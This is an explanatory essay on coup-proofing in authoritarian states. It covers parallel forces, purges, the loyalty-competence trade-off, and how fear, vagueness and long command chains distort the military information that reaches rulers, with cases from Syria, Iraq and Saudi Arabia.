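# Coup-proofing and the military information that reaches rulers

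## Coups, coup-proofing and the information a ruler needs

Coup-proofing is the set of measures a ruler takes to make a military coup less likely to happen or to succeed. A ruler may raise a second army to watch the first, give the important commands to relatives and party members, plant informers among the officers, and keep generals from meeting one another. These measures seem to work at least in part, but they may also stop officers from keeping the ruler informed, which could help explain why some governments blunder into wars. The officers whom the ruler distrusts are the same people who report on the condition of the army, the strength of the enemy and the progress of a battle.

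### What a coup requires

A coup is an illegal attempt by soldiers or other state insiders to remove the ruler. *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne 2011) uses a similar definition for its worldwide dataset. It leaves out popular uprisings, which come from outside the state, and civil wars. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* (Zhu 2024) uses an updated version of the dataset and counts 491 attempts since 1950, 245 of them successful. The word once had nearly the opposite sense. *A Coup at the Capitol?* (Powell, Ben Hammou and colleagues 2022) traces it to the French scholar Gabriel Naudé, who in 1639 applied it to bold and lawless acts by princes themselves.

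Coup plotters are usually few. Edward Luttwak, who wrote a well-known handbook on coups in the 1960s, described a coup as the infiltration of a small but critical part of the state, which the plotters then use to cut the government off from the rest. Most of the army is therefore outside the plot, and the plotters need it to stand aside. Whether it does depends largely on what each officer expects the others to do. The political scientist Naunihal Singh interviewed officers in Ghana who had taken part in coups on either side. Most told him that their political beliefs had little to do with their choice, according to *When the world's at stake*, a review of Singh's book in War on the Rocks. They backed the side that looked more likely to win, for their own sake and that of their soldiers. If enough officers expect the plotters to win, nobody resists and the plotters win. With enough agreement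 in advance, the plotters may be able to take power just by announcing that they have it, without moving any troops.

So a plotter has to talk to some officers secretly beforehand and then very quickly persuade many others that the outcome is already decided. Coup-proofing interferes with either the secret talks or the rapid persuasion.

An army strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to remove the ruler, a problem political scientists call the guardianship dilemma. Weakening the army lowers the risk of a coup but increases the danger from rebels and foreign states. Coup-proofing is an attempt to get around the dilemma by keeping large forces while making it hard for them to act together against the ruler.

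### The tools, from a plotter's position

*Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan 1999) identifies five elements common to Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria. The regimes relied on family, ethnic and religious loyalties, kept an armed force parallel to the regular one, ran several security agencies that watched the army and each other, gave regular officers technical training, and paid for it all. Rulers elsewhere have also rotated and purged officers, appointed political officers, and limited contact between commanders. The effects of these measures are easiest to see from the position of an officer who wants to start a coup.

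An officer plotting a coup has to recruit others, and anyone he approaches may inform on him. Suppose each officer approached has a 5 percent chance of informing, independently of the others. A plot that needs ten officers then has about a 60 percent chance of staying secret, compared with about 13 percent for one that needs forty. Much of coup-proofing consists of raising the number of people a plotter needs, or the chance that any one of them will inform.

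Rulers can make coups harder by maintaining parallel forces, a practice political scientists call counterbalancing. These forces may be presidential guards, militarized police or party militias. In Hamilton College's *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic*, the political scientist Erica De Bruin explains that they must report to the regime outside the military chain of command and be able to reach the places that plotters must seize. Quinlivan adds that a parallel force must be able to fight disloyal units near the capital, so it needs heavy weapons and the confidence to use them, but it need not be able to beat the regular army in a civil war.

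Overlapping security agencies raise the chance that a plot will be betrayed. A plotter who has won over one agency still has to worry about the others, and each agency has a reason to expose what its rivals missed. Some rulers fill the most sensitive posts by family, sect or party, choosing people who expect to fall with the ruler, so a plotter has little to offer them. Complicity can have the same effect. Quinlivan notes that members of the Iraqi security services who had taken part in the regime's abuses knew they could not simply change sides.

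Rotation moves commanders to new posts before they can build a personal following or learn whom to trust. Purges remove suspects and frighten everyone else, although officers who expect to be purged next may attempt a coup first. A political officer is a party representative inside a unit who reports separately from its commander. In some armies the political officer must also approve the commander's orders, so a plotter needs both of them to move a battalion.

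Limits on joint training and on contact between commanders give plotters less practice in working together and make it harder to conspire unnoticed, because generals who never normally meet would attract attention by meeting. The limits can extend to equipment. Quinlivan reports that the Saudi air force commonly restricted fuel, and therefore range, on training flights.

Rulers can pay officers to reduce their wish to rebel. In Syria, which had less oil money than its neighbors, import licenses and tolerated smuggling served partly as pay. According to *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état*, resources should make an army less willing to intervene, but they also make it more capable if it does. Albrecht and Eibl (2018), using data from the Middle East and North Africa, argue that senior officers and junior combat officers have different incentives and opportunities, and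 that the best defense depends on which group is plotting.

Quinlivan includes technical training on the list because, in this account, a skilled officer can calculate how much force a coup would take. An officer facing a parallel army concludes that the plot needs several times that army's strength, so he draws up detailed plans and tries to coordinate many units, which gives the security agencies much more to find. This is an argument about how officers think, and Quinlivan does not measure the effect. By contrast, formal models of loyalty give reasons for a ruler to prefer the less able officer.

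### Three regimes that survived

Saudi Arabia's coup-proofing is largely geographical. After a defense survey in 1974, the kingdom stationed its regular army in military cities near the borders and invasion routes. It garrisoned large units of the National Guard between the army and Riyadh, so a rebellious army column would have to get past the Guard to reach the capital. The Guard recruits from tribes that had stood by the founding king, Ibn Saud.

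Syria shows how far a ruler can rely on a trusted minority. Quinlivan calculates how many men the Alawites, President Hafez al-Asad's religious community, could supply to the security forces. Alawites made up 12 percent of the population, and men aged 20 to 39 were 11.4 percent of Syrians. If every Alawite man of that age had joined, they would have numbered 13.7 per 1,000 inhabitants. That is high for an orderly country (the United States has slightly more than 2 uniformed police officers per 1,000) but below the 20 or so that a serious internal conflict may require. A community of this size can fill a guard force and the key commands, but a large field army has to recruit from nearly all the rest of the population. The ruler keeps the second force because many soldiers in the field army come from outside the group he trusts.

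The second force can itself threaten the ruler. Asad's brother Rifaat commanded the Defense Companies, four brigades that formed the largest body of troops in Damascus. Asad fell ill in late 1983 and began to suspect that Rifaat meant to succeed him. He brought other special units and part of an armored division into the capital, and the two sides confronted each other there for about a month in early 1984. The confrontation ended when the brothers met and Rifaat gave way. Asad had enough rival forces to block a quick seizure of power, but he needed several, each under a different commander.

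In June 1973, Nazim Kzar, the sole security chief of Iraq's ruling Baath Party, nearly succeeded in a coup. The regime afterwards created more security agencies. It also kept a separate Republican Guard, which Saddam Hussein later expanded.

Quinlivan's evidence that coup-proofing works is that the three regimes were still in power in 1999, but a study of survivors cannot show that coup-proofing saved them. Coups had certainly become rarer. He counts fifteen successful ones in Syria between 1949 and 1970, and none after Asad took power. (The count depends on the definition. Zhu's tabulation has only eight Syrian successes since 1950, or eleven with Quinlivan's three for 1949.) *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, which covers the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, supports the more modest claim that coup-proofing broke the cycle in which one coup led to the next and gave rulers more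 time in office. However, a ruler's risk of falling to a coup stayed constant over those longer periods.

### What counterbalancing does to the odds

De Bruin's work is the best test of the most important coup-proofing tool, because it includes rulers who failed. She used more than 2,200 sources, including government documents, news reports and coup participants' memoirs, to build a dataset of security forces in 110 countries over fifty years (Duck of Minerva, *6+1 Questions*, 2021).

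De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, found that coup attempts were less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalanced. To learn why, she examined sixteen attempts, of which twelve failed and four succeeded. She found that the willingness of some soldiers to resist mattered more than the difficulty of coordinating divided forces. Members of a presidential guard expect a new government to demote or disband them, so they have a reason to fight, while officers in a unified army can usually expect to keep their posts. If she is right, part of the protection comes from the mere existence of a rival force, and a ruler might be able to keep the guard while still letting the generals talk to each other. This explanation is based on only sixteen cases, which provide no evidence about rotation or informers.

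Counterbalancing did not reduce the number of attempts. Creating a new force raised the risk of an attempt in the following year, apparently because regular soldiers resented it. In an invented example, plotters try a coup in 10 percent of years and succeed half the time, so the ruler has a 5 percent annual chance of losing power. A rival force that cuts the success rate to 30 percent lowers this chance to 3 percent. But if building the force doubles the chance of an attempt for a year, the ruler's chance of losing power that year is 6 percent, which is higher than it would be without the force.

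The kind of force seems to matter. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*, a review of De Bruin's 2020 book, reports that new militias and intelligence services raised the risk of a coup attempt, while new presidential guards and militarized police had no statistically significant effect. Her case studies fit this pattern only roughly. Coup-proofing succeeded with militarized police in Sierra Leone and Cuba and failed with a militia in Mali, but it also failed with a presidential guard in Ghana.

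De Bruin acknowledges that creating a new force may not be what provokes a coup attempt, since rulers who already face a restless army are more likely both to create one and to suffer an attempt. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) examines how dictators manage to divide their forces without provoking the army, and starts from the view that timing is essential. De Bruin also finds that an armed rival force makes a coup attempt more likely to grow into a civil war.

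### Four kinds of information

A ruler who has arranged the armed forces in this way still has to decide whether to threaten, fight, retreat or settle. Those decisions require four kinds of information, which come from different sources.

- **The state of the ruler's own forces.** This covers how many soldiers are present, whether the tanks run, how well units have trained together, and whether they will fight. Nearly all of it comes from the officers who are responsible for any shortcomings.
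- **The enemy's strength.** Foreign newspapers, diplomats and allies can help here, so the ruler depends less on the army. But in Syria each of the major security services could handle both foreign intelligence and internal security, and an agency that spends its time on disloyal colonels has less of it for foreign tanks.
- **Events in battle.** Commanders at the front know first, and what they know goes out of date within hours. Quinlivan thinks that coup-proofed armies have a fair chance in carefully planned operations under trusted commanders, and a poor one when the pace strains the flow of information between separate chains of command.
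- **The likely result of a war.** Nobody can observe this in advance. Someone has to combine the first two kinds of information with a judgment about allies, endurance and luck, and it helps if people from different services can argue about it openly.

Secrecy can undermine the last of these even when nobody lies. Iraq's chief of staff in 1990 later reported that the Republican Guard had invaded Kuwait without his knowledge. If his account is right, he could not have warned anyone beforehand how the war might end.

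### Weak armies and ignorant rulers

Coup-proofing can weaken an army and can also leave the ruler with bad information. Bad information can make an army fight worse, but the two problems are distinct, because a ruler may know perfectly well that the army is weak.

In the Arab-Israeli War of 1973, Syria weakened its initial assault by choice. Egypt and Syria had both just received several hundred T-62 tanks from the Soviet Union. Egypt gave them to new front-line brigades that led the fighting in the Sinai. Syria gave them to the Republican Guard and to two divisions that it held back from the initial assault, so the divisions that made the surprise attack had older tanks. Quinlivan treats this as a cost of coup-proofing, and it probably was one. But it is not evidence that Asad was misinformed, because a government that decides where its best tanks go presumably knows which divisions lack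 them.

A ruler who understands the weakness can also act on it. Powell (2014), in *Regime Vulnerability and the Diversionary Threat of Force*, theorizes that leaders with strong structural coup-proofing lose both the incentive and the ability to start conflicts abroad as a distraction from trouble at home. Suppose a ruler has twelve divisions on paper, but only five can fight (the numbers are again invented). A ruler who knows this would sensibly avoid wars that need twelve, but one who believes all twelve can fight could start such a war, with disastrous results.

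Quinlivan says that parallel forces distort "a true perception" of what a country's military can do. He means that weapons inventories and lists of units make such an army look stronger than it would be in combat. Foreign analysts who rely on those lists can overestimate the army, and the ruler may or may not make the same mistake. A defeat alone does not show that the ruler was badly informed. That requires evidence of what the ruler heard and believed before the fighting, such as minutes, recordings, orders that make sense only on false assumptions, or testimony from people who were present.

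## Why rulers prefer loyal officers to able ones

What a ruler learns about the army depends first on who does the reporting. Rulers choose these people, and many seem to prefer loyal officers to able ones. Political scientists call this choice the loyalty-competence trade-off. The reason for the trade-off is not obvious, since plenty of people are both loyal and good at their jobs, and a ruler with a whole officer corps to choose from should be able to find some. Researchers have built several formal models (simplified games in which each player does whatever benefits them most) to try to explain how ability itself could make a subordinate less loyal.

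### The adviser who can judge a plot

The best-known explanation comes from "Dictators and Their Viziers" (2011), by the economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin. Viziers were chief ministers in many Muslim states, but here the word means any close subordinates on whom a dictator relies. One of the two economists wrote in The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013) that able subordinates tend to recognize the leader's weaknesses and switch sides, so dictators generally appoint less able people who will stay. The political scientist Scott Gehlbach calls their model the first of this trade-off between loyalty and ability in autocracies.

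In the model, the ruler hires a vizier to deal with an enemy who may be weak or strong. The vizier knows more about the enemy than the ruler does, and an abler vizier judges the enemy's strength more accurately. The vizier can act against the enemy or betray the ruler by doing nothing. According to *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015), which criticizes the model, better judgment makes betrayal more tempting, so an able vizier costs more to keep loyal, and the ruler hires someone less able and cheaper. The ruler still avoids complete fools, because they cannot tell a weak enemy from a strong one and would waste resources.

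An invented example shows how judgment alone can make an officer disloyal. Suppose two officers have the same ambitions and the same feelings about the ruler, but only one can always tell which plots will succeed. Thirty percent of plots succeed. For either officer, joining a successful plot is worth +10, joining a failed one is worth -10, and staying loyal is worth 0. The officer who cannot tell good plots from bad expects 0.3 × 10 - 0.7 × 10 = -4 from joining, so he stays loyal. The officer who can tell joins the 30 percent that succeed and refuses the rest.

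Most officers fall somewhere in between. Out of 100 plots, an officer who judges both good and bad ones correctly 80 percent of the time would join 24 that succeed and 14 that fail, so he gains by plotting. An officer who is right only 60 percent of the time would join 18 that succeed and 28 that fail, so he does better by staying out. The dividing line in this example is 70 percent. A ruler can safely employ anyone below it, which may be why the model leads to mediocre viziers rather than hopeless ones.

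The example also helps explain why, in Quinlivan's account of coup-proofing, rulers give officers technical training so that they can see how hard a coup would be. If rival forces and informers cut the share of plots that would succeed from 30 percent to 5 percent, an officer has to be right about whether a plot would succeed more than 95 percent of the time before joining plots is worthwhile. So a well-protected ruler can probably risk having abler officers, while a weak one is more likely to need mediocre ones.

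This matters for the ruler's information because judging a plot and judging an army take much the same skill. Both require knowing which units are ready, whom they will obey and how strong the other side is. A ruler who keeps good judges out of high posts will get worse assessments even if every remaining officer is honest. (Punishing officers for candor adds to the damage, but the argument does not depend on it.)

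*Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* presents a later model in which this problem reinforces itself. Repression reduces the immediate threat to a dictator but raises the future stakes, so the dictator puts more weight on loyalty and less on competence. As a result, the regime makes worse decisions.

None of this measures how often real rulers reason this way. The Moscow Times article calls the original a "toy model", useful for a rough idea but often impractical for precise estimates.

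### Subordinates with somewhere else to go

Ability could also weaken loyalty even if able subordinates have no special insight into plots. *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (Zakharov, 2016) models a subordinate who performs a task for the dictator, such as carrying out economic policy, and also chooses how loyal to be. His loyalty determines the dictator's chance of survival, and it depends on his outside options, meaning what he could expect if the dictator fell. Subordinates with poor outside options are more loyal, and able people usually have better ones.

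Suppose two officers each receive 6 from the present ruler (the numbers are invented). The abler one could expect 5 from the next ruler, who will also need good officers, while the other could expect 1. Each can raise the present ruler's chance of survival by 10 percentage points through extra effort, which is worthwhile to the officer only if he gains more than 0.3. The abler officer would gain 0.1 × (6 - 5) = 0.1, so he does not make the effort, but the other would gain 0.1 × (6 - 1) = 0.5, so he does.

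The two explanations have different consequences for what a ruler knows. In Egorov and Sonin's model, the ruler avoids officers with good judgment. In Zakharov's, the ruler avoids officers with any skill that a successor would value, which may or may not include skill in assessing armies. A ruler worried about an able officer's outside options could also keep him by making him unemployable elsewhere. The Iraqi security men Quinlivan describes were in roughly that position, because their part in the regime's abuses left them unable to change sides.

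### A case for hiring the ablest general

McMahon and Slantchev think the trade-off between loyalty and ability is a false choice. In their model, a ruler picks a single general's social group, his ability and the resources he will command. The general then decides whether to attempt a coup, and whoever ends up in charge must face an external threat, which can be foreign or domestic. Their main point is that this threat remains after a coup, so a general who wants to enjoy power must defeat the ruler's guards and then the enemy.

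In the model, an army's strength is the general's ability multiplied by his resources. An army of strength *s* beats an opponent of size *t* with probability *s*/(*s* + *t*). In McMahon and Slantchev's illustrations, ruling is worth 1, a loyal general's position is worth 0.25, attempting a coup reduces the general's payoff by 0.30, and the ruler's guards have size 1. The external threat has size 1 when small and 4 when large.

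An army of strength 4 is the ruler's best choice against the large threat once its cost is counted. It beats the guards 80 percent of the time and the large threat 50 percent of the time. A loyal general expects 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125, while a disloyal one expects 0.8 × 0.5 - 0.30 = 0.10, so he stays loyal. Against the small threat, the same army wins 80 percent of the time. Loyalty is then worth 0.20 and a coup 0.34, so the general rebels. The larger threat keeps him loyal because it is more likely to defeat him after he takes power.

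A ruler who knows the size of the threat can always prevent a coup. If the threat is small, the ruler holds the army to a strength of about 2.2, although 3 would be better for fighting. This lowers the chance of beating the threat from 75 to 69 percent. Problems arise when only the general knows the size. If the ruler prepares for a small threat and faces a large one, the army has about a 35 percent chance of winning instead of 50 percent. If the ruler prepares for a large threat and faces a small one, the general may use the army in a coup. McMahon and Slantchev conclude that uncertainty about threats, not the threats themselves, puts rulers in danger.

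If this argument is right, bad information causes coups and may also result from coup-proofing. A general who knows that the threat is small has a reason to mislead the ruler, who would shrink the general's army if he knew.

The ruler in this model always hires the most able general available, because resources cost money and ability does not. A general who is twice as able needs half the resources to reach the same strength, and at the same strength he is no more tempted to rebel. The ruler therefore controls the risk of rebellion by setting the general's budget rather than by hiring someone less able.

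This conclusion depends heavily on what competence means. McMahon and Slantchev define it as the ability to win fights and assume that every general, able or not, sees the threat perfectly, whereas Egorov and Sonin define it as the ability to see the threat. McMahon and Slantchev object that a notion of competence unrelated to defeating the enemy is odd, because a ruler gains nothing by saving on a vizier's pay if he then loses to the enemy. The criticism is fair, but rulers may still have reason to fear generals with good judgment. A ruler might want generals who fight well and judge politics badly, but those who fight well probably tend to judge politics well too.

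McMahon and Slantchev also offer some evidence from Iraq, where Saddam Hussein kept most of his high command after the war with Iran ended in 1988. If he had tolerated able commanders only because he needed them against Iran, he should have removed them once the war was over. Of the 27 men besides Saddam who served in the high command in 1987 or 1988, eleven kept their positions in the first few years after the war, eight were promoted, two died, two retired, and the fate of four is unknown. Even if Saddam purged all four, he kept 19 of the 25 who were still alive, or 76 percent.

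This is weak evidence against the trade-off. The men had served Saddam through a dangerous war, so they had shown loyalty as well as ability, and he may have kept them for either reason. Iraq also invaded Kuwait in August 1990, so he could do without good commanders only briefly.

### Officers who can outlive the ruler

In McMahon and Slantchev's model, a general who loses to the external threat ends up with nothing, just like the ruler. Paine (2022), in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, disputes this. Disloyal officers can either seize power themselves or stand aside while a popular uprising or a rebellion removes the ruler. Competent armies often survive such a change of regime intact, because the new government also needs an army. Paine argues that dictators fear competent armies more for this reason than because of the danger of a coup.

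In the earlier example, the general facing the large threat expected 0.125 from loyalty and 0.10 from a coup. Suppose now that the rebels would keep him in a post worth 0.20 to him. He would then prefer serving them to either staying loyal or staging a coup, so the severe threat that was supposed to keep him loyal gives him a reason to abandon the ruler. (This extension is an illustration, not Paine's calculation.) The reasoning is close to Zakharov's, with the rebels as the next employer.

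Paine argues that a severe threat makes an able army safe for the ruler only if the threat comes from a radical movement that would destroy the officers too. An army facing revolutionaries who intend to abolish it has strong reason to fight, but one facing a moderate opposition may prefer to negotiate. Paine therefore expects rulers to put competence first only in narrow circumstances. This view seems more realistic than McMahon and Slantchev's assumption when the threat is domestic. It is less clear how far Paine's view applies to foreign invasion, since a conqueror may or may not have a use for the defeated army.

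### When rulers purge

All of these models concern whom a ruler would like to employ, but hiring those people often means removing others, who may fight back. In Uganda, President Milton Obote tried to undermine his army commander, Idi Amin, who overthrew him in 1971. In Pakistan in 1999, Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif dismissed the army chief, Pervez Musharraf, while Musharraf was abroad. Musharraf's supporters refused to obey the new chief, and within 17 hours of the announcement the army had taken the key state buildings and arrested Sharif.

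These cases suggest that fear alone doesn't explain when rulers purge. Sudduth (2016), in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships*, argues that rulers purge officers when the officers are temporarily too weak to respond. In Sudduth's model, a purge takes time to work because dismissed officers keep their followers for a while. The officers therefore compare their chance of a successful coup now with their chance after the purge has taken effect.

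Suppose a coup would have a 20 percent chance of success today and, without a purge, a 50 percent chance next year. The ruler can remove enough officers to bring next year's chance down to 20 percent, and the officers gain nothing by rebelling today. A larger purge would provoke them to rebel. Now suppose the chance is 50 percent today and would be the same next year. Any purge would leave the officers weaker than they are now, so they would rebel at once. The ruler therefore leaves them alone, even though a coup today is much more likely to succeed than in the first case.

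One such opportunity comes just after a successful coup, when few people are willing to try another. Sudduth therefore expected leaders who had recently taken power in a coup to purge more. She tested this on 438 leaders in 111 authoritarian countries from 1969 to 2003, using news reports of dismissals and demotions. The results strongly supported the prediction, but they also fit other explanations, since a leader who has just taken power in a coup has learned who opposed it and has jobs to give to those who helped.

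The ruler in the model purges officers while they are weak, and does so only for fear of a coup once they recover. This finding undermines the habit of reading a purge as a sign that a ruler is in immediate trouble. It also complicates the evidence that purges work. Sudduth (2026), in *Double-Edged Swords*, reports that a leader who has purged the military in the previous three years is nearly 13 percent less likely to be successfully removed. If rulers purge when the army is weak, some of that difference may have existed before the purge.

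Research on who loses his post has similar findings. Goldring and Matthews (2021), in *To Purge or Not to Purge?*, found that dictators are more likely to purge first-generation elites, who have stronger bargaining positions and better connections. This is compatible with Sudduth's argument, because a ruler can wait until the elite as a whole is weak and then remove its strongest members. *The Dictator's Inner Circle* finds that the risk of dismissal for cabinet ministers in sub-Saharan Africa rises at first, then drops once they are fully entrenched. It attributes much of the widespread incompetence in these governments to leaders' concern for their own survival. However, this second study covers ministers rather than generals, and neither study shows that rulers target people for their good judgment, since a powerful officer may be able or just well connected.

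### Loyalty and ability together

Some rulers seem to get officers who are both loyal and able. The simplest way is to recruit able people from a group that already does well under the regime. McMahon and Slantchev point out that privileged groups often have better access to education, so a ruler who recruits from them does not have to accept poor officers. In their account, the ruler can also give these officers more resources, because they have less to gain from a coup. This works less well when the group is small, as with Syria's Alawites, because there are fewer able people to choose from. The ruler also has to recognize ability. Saddam seems to have wanted competent commanders at first, but wrongly believed that good party men would be competent.

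A shared history can also help a ruler and his officers trust each other. Meng and Paine argue in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability* that regimes founded in rebellion are typically very durable because their leaders share power with military elites. A rebel leader has to delegate to top commanders to win battles. After victory, they have worked together long enough for promises to share power to be believable, and the commanders have less reason to seize it. A ruler who inherits an army, or takes one over in a coup, cannot easily create this kind of trust.

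Foreign danger is the other likely reason for rulers to promote able officers, and some evidence suggests that they respond to it. Sudduth cites research showing that Chinese leaders promoted officers with combat experience more often when foreign threats were high, including after the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. Saddam promoted abler officers when he feared losing to Iran. But Sudduth adds that leaders who fear both a coup and a foreign enemy often put their own survival first, and sometimes keep purging officers. A ruler also has to know that the danger is serious before he relaxes controls on the army, and this is one of the things mediocre officers are least able to tell him.

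## How fear and divided commands corrupt military reports

Coup-proofing can corrupt military information through poor judgment, concealment or fragmentation. A ruler who fills the high command with loyal but mediocre officers will probably get mediocre reports, because those officers do not see the truth. Able officers may know that a division is unfit to fight and say that it is ready. And when the organization is too divided, each officer may report honestly on his own unit while nobody can put the reports together. These problems often occur together, but they leave different traces and have different remedies.

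### When hiding bad news pays

Consider an officer who knows that his division cannot fight. If he says so, the ruler may punish him for defeatism. If he hides it, the ruler may find out later and punish him for lying. An officer who cares only about avoiding punishment will hide the news when

chance of punishment for candor × cost of that punishment > chance of exposure × cost of exposure.

Suppose an officer with bad news has a 30 percent risk of being punished if he reports it and a 10 percent risk if he hides it, and the punishment is the same either way. He does better by hiding it. To change his mind through severity alone, the ruler would have to make the penalty for hiding bad news more than three times as bad as the penalty for reporting it, which is difficult if officers who report it already risk prison or death. It would be simpler to stop punishing honest reports, but a ruler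 who fears a coup may not be able to tell an honest warning from an excuse for disobedience.

Some coup-proofing measures probably give officers more reason to hide bad news. Purges make it more dangerous to displease the ruler. Rotation lowers the risk of exposure, because an officer who expects to move within a year can leave his successor to discover the truth. Talmadge (2016), in *Different Threats, Different Militaries*, expects regimes that fear coups to have a "shoot the messenger" climate, in which officers are reluctant to report what their superiors do not want to hear.

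Lies are also hard to take back. Suppose a commander has 80 working tanks but reports 90, and a year later he has 70. If he now reports the true number, he will appear to have lost 20 tanks when only 10 have broken down, so he will have to invent an excuse or confess. If he reports 80, the reported loss matches the real one, but his count is still 10 too high.

In *The Dictator's Dilemma*, Putkaradze (2023) builds a mathematical model on this reasoning. A ruler sets a target, such as a level of arms production, and corrects any shortfall he can see. His advisers hide a growing part of the shortfall, and he sees only the rest. His control works well for a few months to a year. Conditions then deteriorate over many years, while he still thinks the government is doing a reasonable job. This result depends heavily on the assumption that advisers never retreat from a lie. When Putkaradze lets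 them quietly correct themselves while the shortfall is small, the simulated country often stays stable, although several shocks close together can still destabilize it.

Officers may shade their reports even when they have no punishment to fear. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, shows that workers have an incentive to conform to a supervisor's opinion when the firm relies on subjective evaluations. In the basic model, as Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* explains it, an employee works to estimate some number, the boss has a rougher estimate of it, and nobody will ever learn more. The boss wants to reward careful work but can judge the employee's estimate only by how close it comes to the boss's own. If a general's inspection finds six of twelve divisions ready but the ruler believes that ten are, for example, the general will look more competent by reporting eight than by reporting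 six. Larger rewards for estimates the boss judges good would make this worse, and Prendergast finds that firms may do best to avoid incentive contracts to keep workers honest.

Some distortion is likely in any army, including those of secure democracies. In October 1950, General Douglas MacArthur assured President Truman that China would not intervene in the Korean War, despite several warnings and evidence that Chinese forces were already in North Korea. An article in War on the Rocks attributes this to self-deception and to a headquarters staff that insulated MacArthur from the warnings. Fear of a coup had nothing to do with it, so the case against coup-proofing must be that it makes a common problem considerably worse.

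### Why reports grow vague

A frightened officer can avoid lying by saying that his division is "broadly ready" and leaving the ruler to guess what that means. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, explain why people with different interests communicate this vaguely. In their model, a sender knows a number that a receiver does not, and sends the receiver a message. The receiver then takes an action that affects them both. Economists call this cheap talk because lying carries no penalty and the receiver cannot check the message. Crawford and Sobel show that the sender in effect reports only which of several ranges the number falls in.

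Suppose a general knows what percentage of the army is ready, and the ruler considers every figure from 0 to 100 equally likely. The ruler wants to plan on the true figure. The general wants the ruler to plan on a figure 10 points higher, because a readier army makes its general look better. If the ruler believed exact reports, the general would add 10 points to each one, so the ruler cannot believe them.

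The general can still credibly say whether readiness is below or above 30 percent. The ruler plans on the middle of the reported range, which is 15 percent after "low" and 65 percent after "high". If readiness is actually 30 percent, the general wants the ruler to plan on 40. That is 25 points from both 15 and 65, so he has no preference between the two reports. If readiness is actually 20 percent, he wants the ruler to plan on 30, and he says "low" because 15 is closer to 30 than 65 is.

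The number of usable ranges shrinks as interests diverge. If the general wants to exaggerate by 1 point, he can distinguish seven ranges. At 5 points he can distinguish three, which run from 0 to 13, 13 to 47 and 47 to 100. At 25 points or more, his words carry no information. Lecture notes from Columbia University show that neighboring ranges differ in width by four times the amount he wants to exaggerate. The widest range is at the top, so his reports are vaguest when the news is good. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* covers the two extremes, in which shared interests allow a fully accurate report and directly opposed interests make talk worthless.

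Coup-proofing plausibly widens the gap between an officer's interests and the ruler's, because it makes the officer's career and safety depend on the ruler's opinion of him. In the model, the ruler knows how large the gap is and allows for it, so the reports he receives are less detailed but don't mislead him on average. Real rulers may misjudge the gap. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes two standard kinds of model: cheap talk, in which lying carries no penalty, and models in which people can withhold information but cannot lie. Real officers fall somewhere between the two, because they face some risk from lying.

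Concern for reputation can have a similar effect. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Professional Advice*, find that an expert in their model can at best communicate the direction of her information, but not its strength. An intelligence chief in that position could tell the ruler that an attack has become more likely, but not by how much.

### What repression hides

Frightened people hide their opinions as well as military facts. Wintrobe (1998) argues in *The Dictator's Dilemma* that dictators cannot know whether their subjects' worship is sincere or merely commanded. His example is the Roman emperor Nero, who was proud of his lyre playing and left for Greece because the cities there kept sending him prizes for it. The more a ruler threatens people, the less they reveal, so a more powerful dictator may have more reason to be afraid. Officers' professions of loyalty are unreliable for the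 same reason, and if every general praises the ruler, the ruler cannot use praise to identify plotters.

Repression does not necessarily make rulers less secure. Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?*, point out that repression hides discontent but also makes that discontent cheaper to suppress, because the security forces are already on the payroll. In their model, a popular ruler always sees signs of public support, and an unpopular ruler also sees them if people are frightened enough.

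In an invented example, a ruler has a 40 percent chance of being popular. Under a mild regime, an unpopular ruler would see signs of support only 10 percent of the time, so seeing them raises the chance that he is popular to 87 percent. Under a harsh regime, he would see them 90 percent of the time, so the chance rises only to 43 percent. The harsh ruler learns almost nothing from these signs, but he can easily send out the police whether or not there is a threat. A ruler may gamble at moderate levels of repression, where signs of support are unreliable but mobilizing the police is still hard enough that he may trust the signs instead. Gehlbach and colleagues give the example of the Romanian leader Nicolae Ceauşescu, who addressed a crowd in Bucharest in late 1989, heard jeers where he expected support, and was dead within four days.

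This way out of the dilemma does not work well in war. A ruler who cannot tell whether the public is hostile can deploy the police as a precaution. But if he cannot tell whether his army is fit to fight, the only comparably easy precaution is to avoid fighting, and he may not realize that he needs one.

### Officers who cannot see the problem

Talmadge argues that rulers who fear coups often not only favor loyal officers over able ones but also remove officers who have proved themselves in combat. In South Vietnam, the head of the American advisory group complained in 1957 that the army was relieving officers who did their jobs efficiently. Tran Van Don, a South Vietnamese general, later said that President Nguyen Van Thieu did not want good men in leading positions because they might mount a coup.

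Talmadge also disputes Quinlivan's view that such regimes encourage technical skill, and finds that they often restrict training. This limits what commanders and rulers can know, because exercises are one of the few ways to learn what an army can do before it has to fight. In the first half of 1969, 66 percent of South Vietnam's maneuver battalions did no training, and 4 percent did a month or more. Their commanders could at least judge them by how they fought in the war. In a peacetime army, a commander whose battalion has never practiced a withdrawal under fire can sincerely believe that it would manage one, and neither threats nor promises of safety would make his report more accurate.

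### Long chains and separate ones

Information can also disappear when every officer is competent and fairly honest. If a report must pass through four levels of command, and each level passes on bad news 80 percent of the time, bad news reaches the ruler about 41 percent of the time (0.8⁴). Good news may arrive every time, because everyone is happy to pass it on.

Downs (1964) argues in *A Theory of Bureaucracy* that distortions often accumulate from level to level, so officials at the top of a tall hierarchy may receive a picture that is too optimistic and too close to their own preconceptions. Tall hierarchies are still useful because, as Econlib's *Bureaucratic Information Gathering* explains, a larger body of experts gathers more information, even though it passes that information on less reliably.

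Downs thought that leaders needed redundant channels and ways to bypass the middle levels so they could check for distortion. If a second, independent chain loses bad news at the same rate as the first, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one of them delivers it. Removing two of the four levels from a single chain gives a 64 percent chance.

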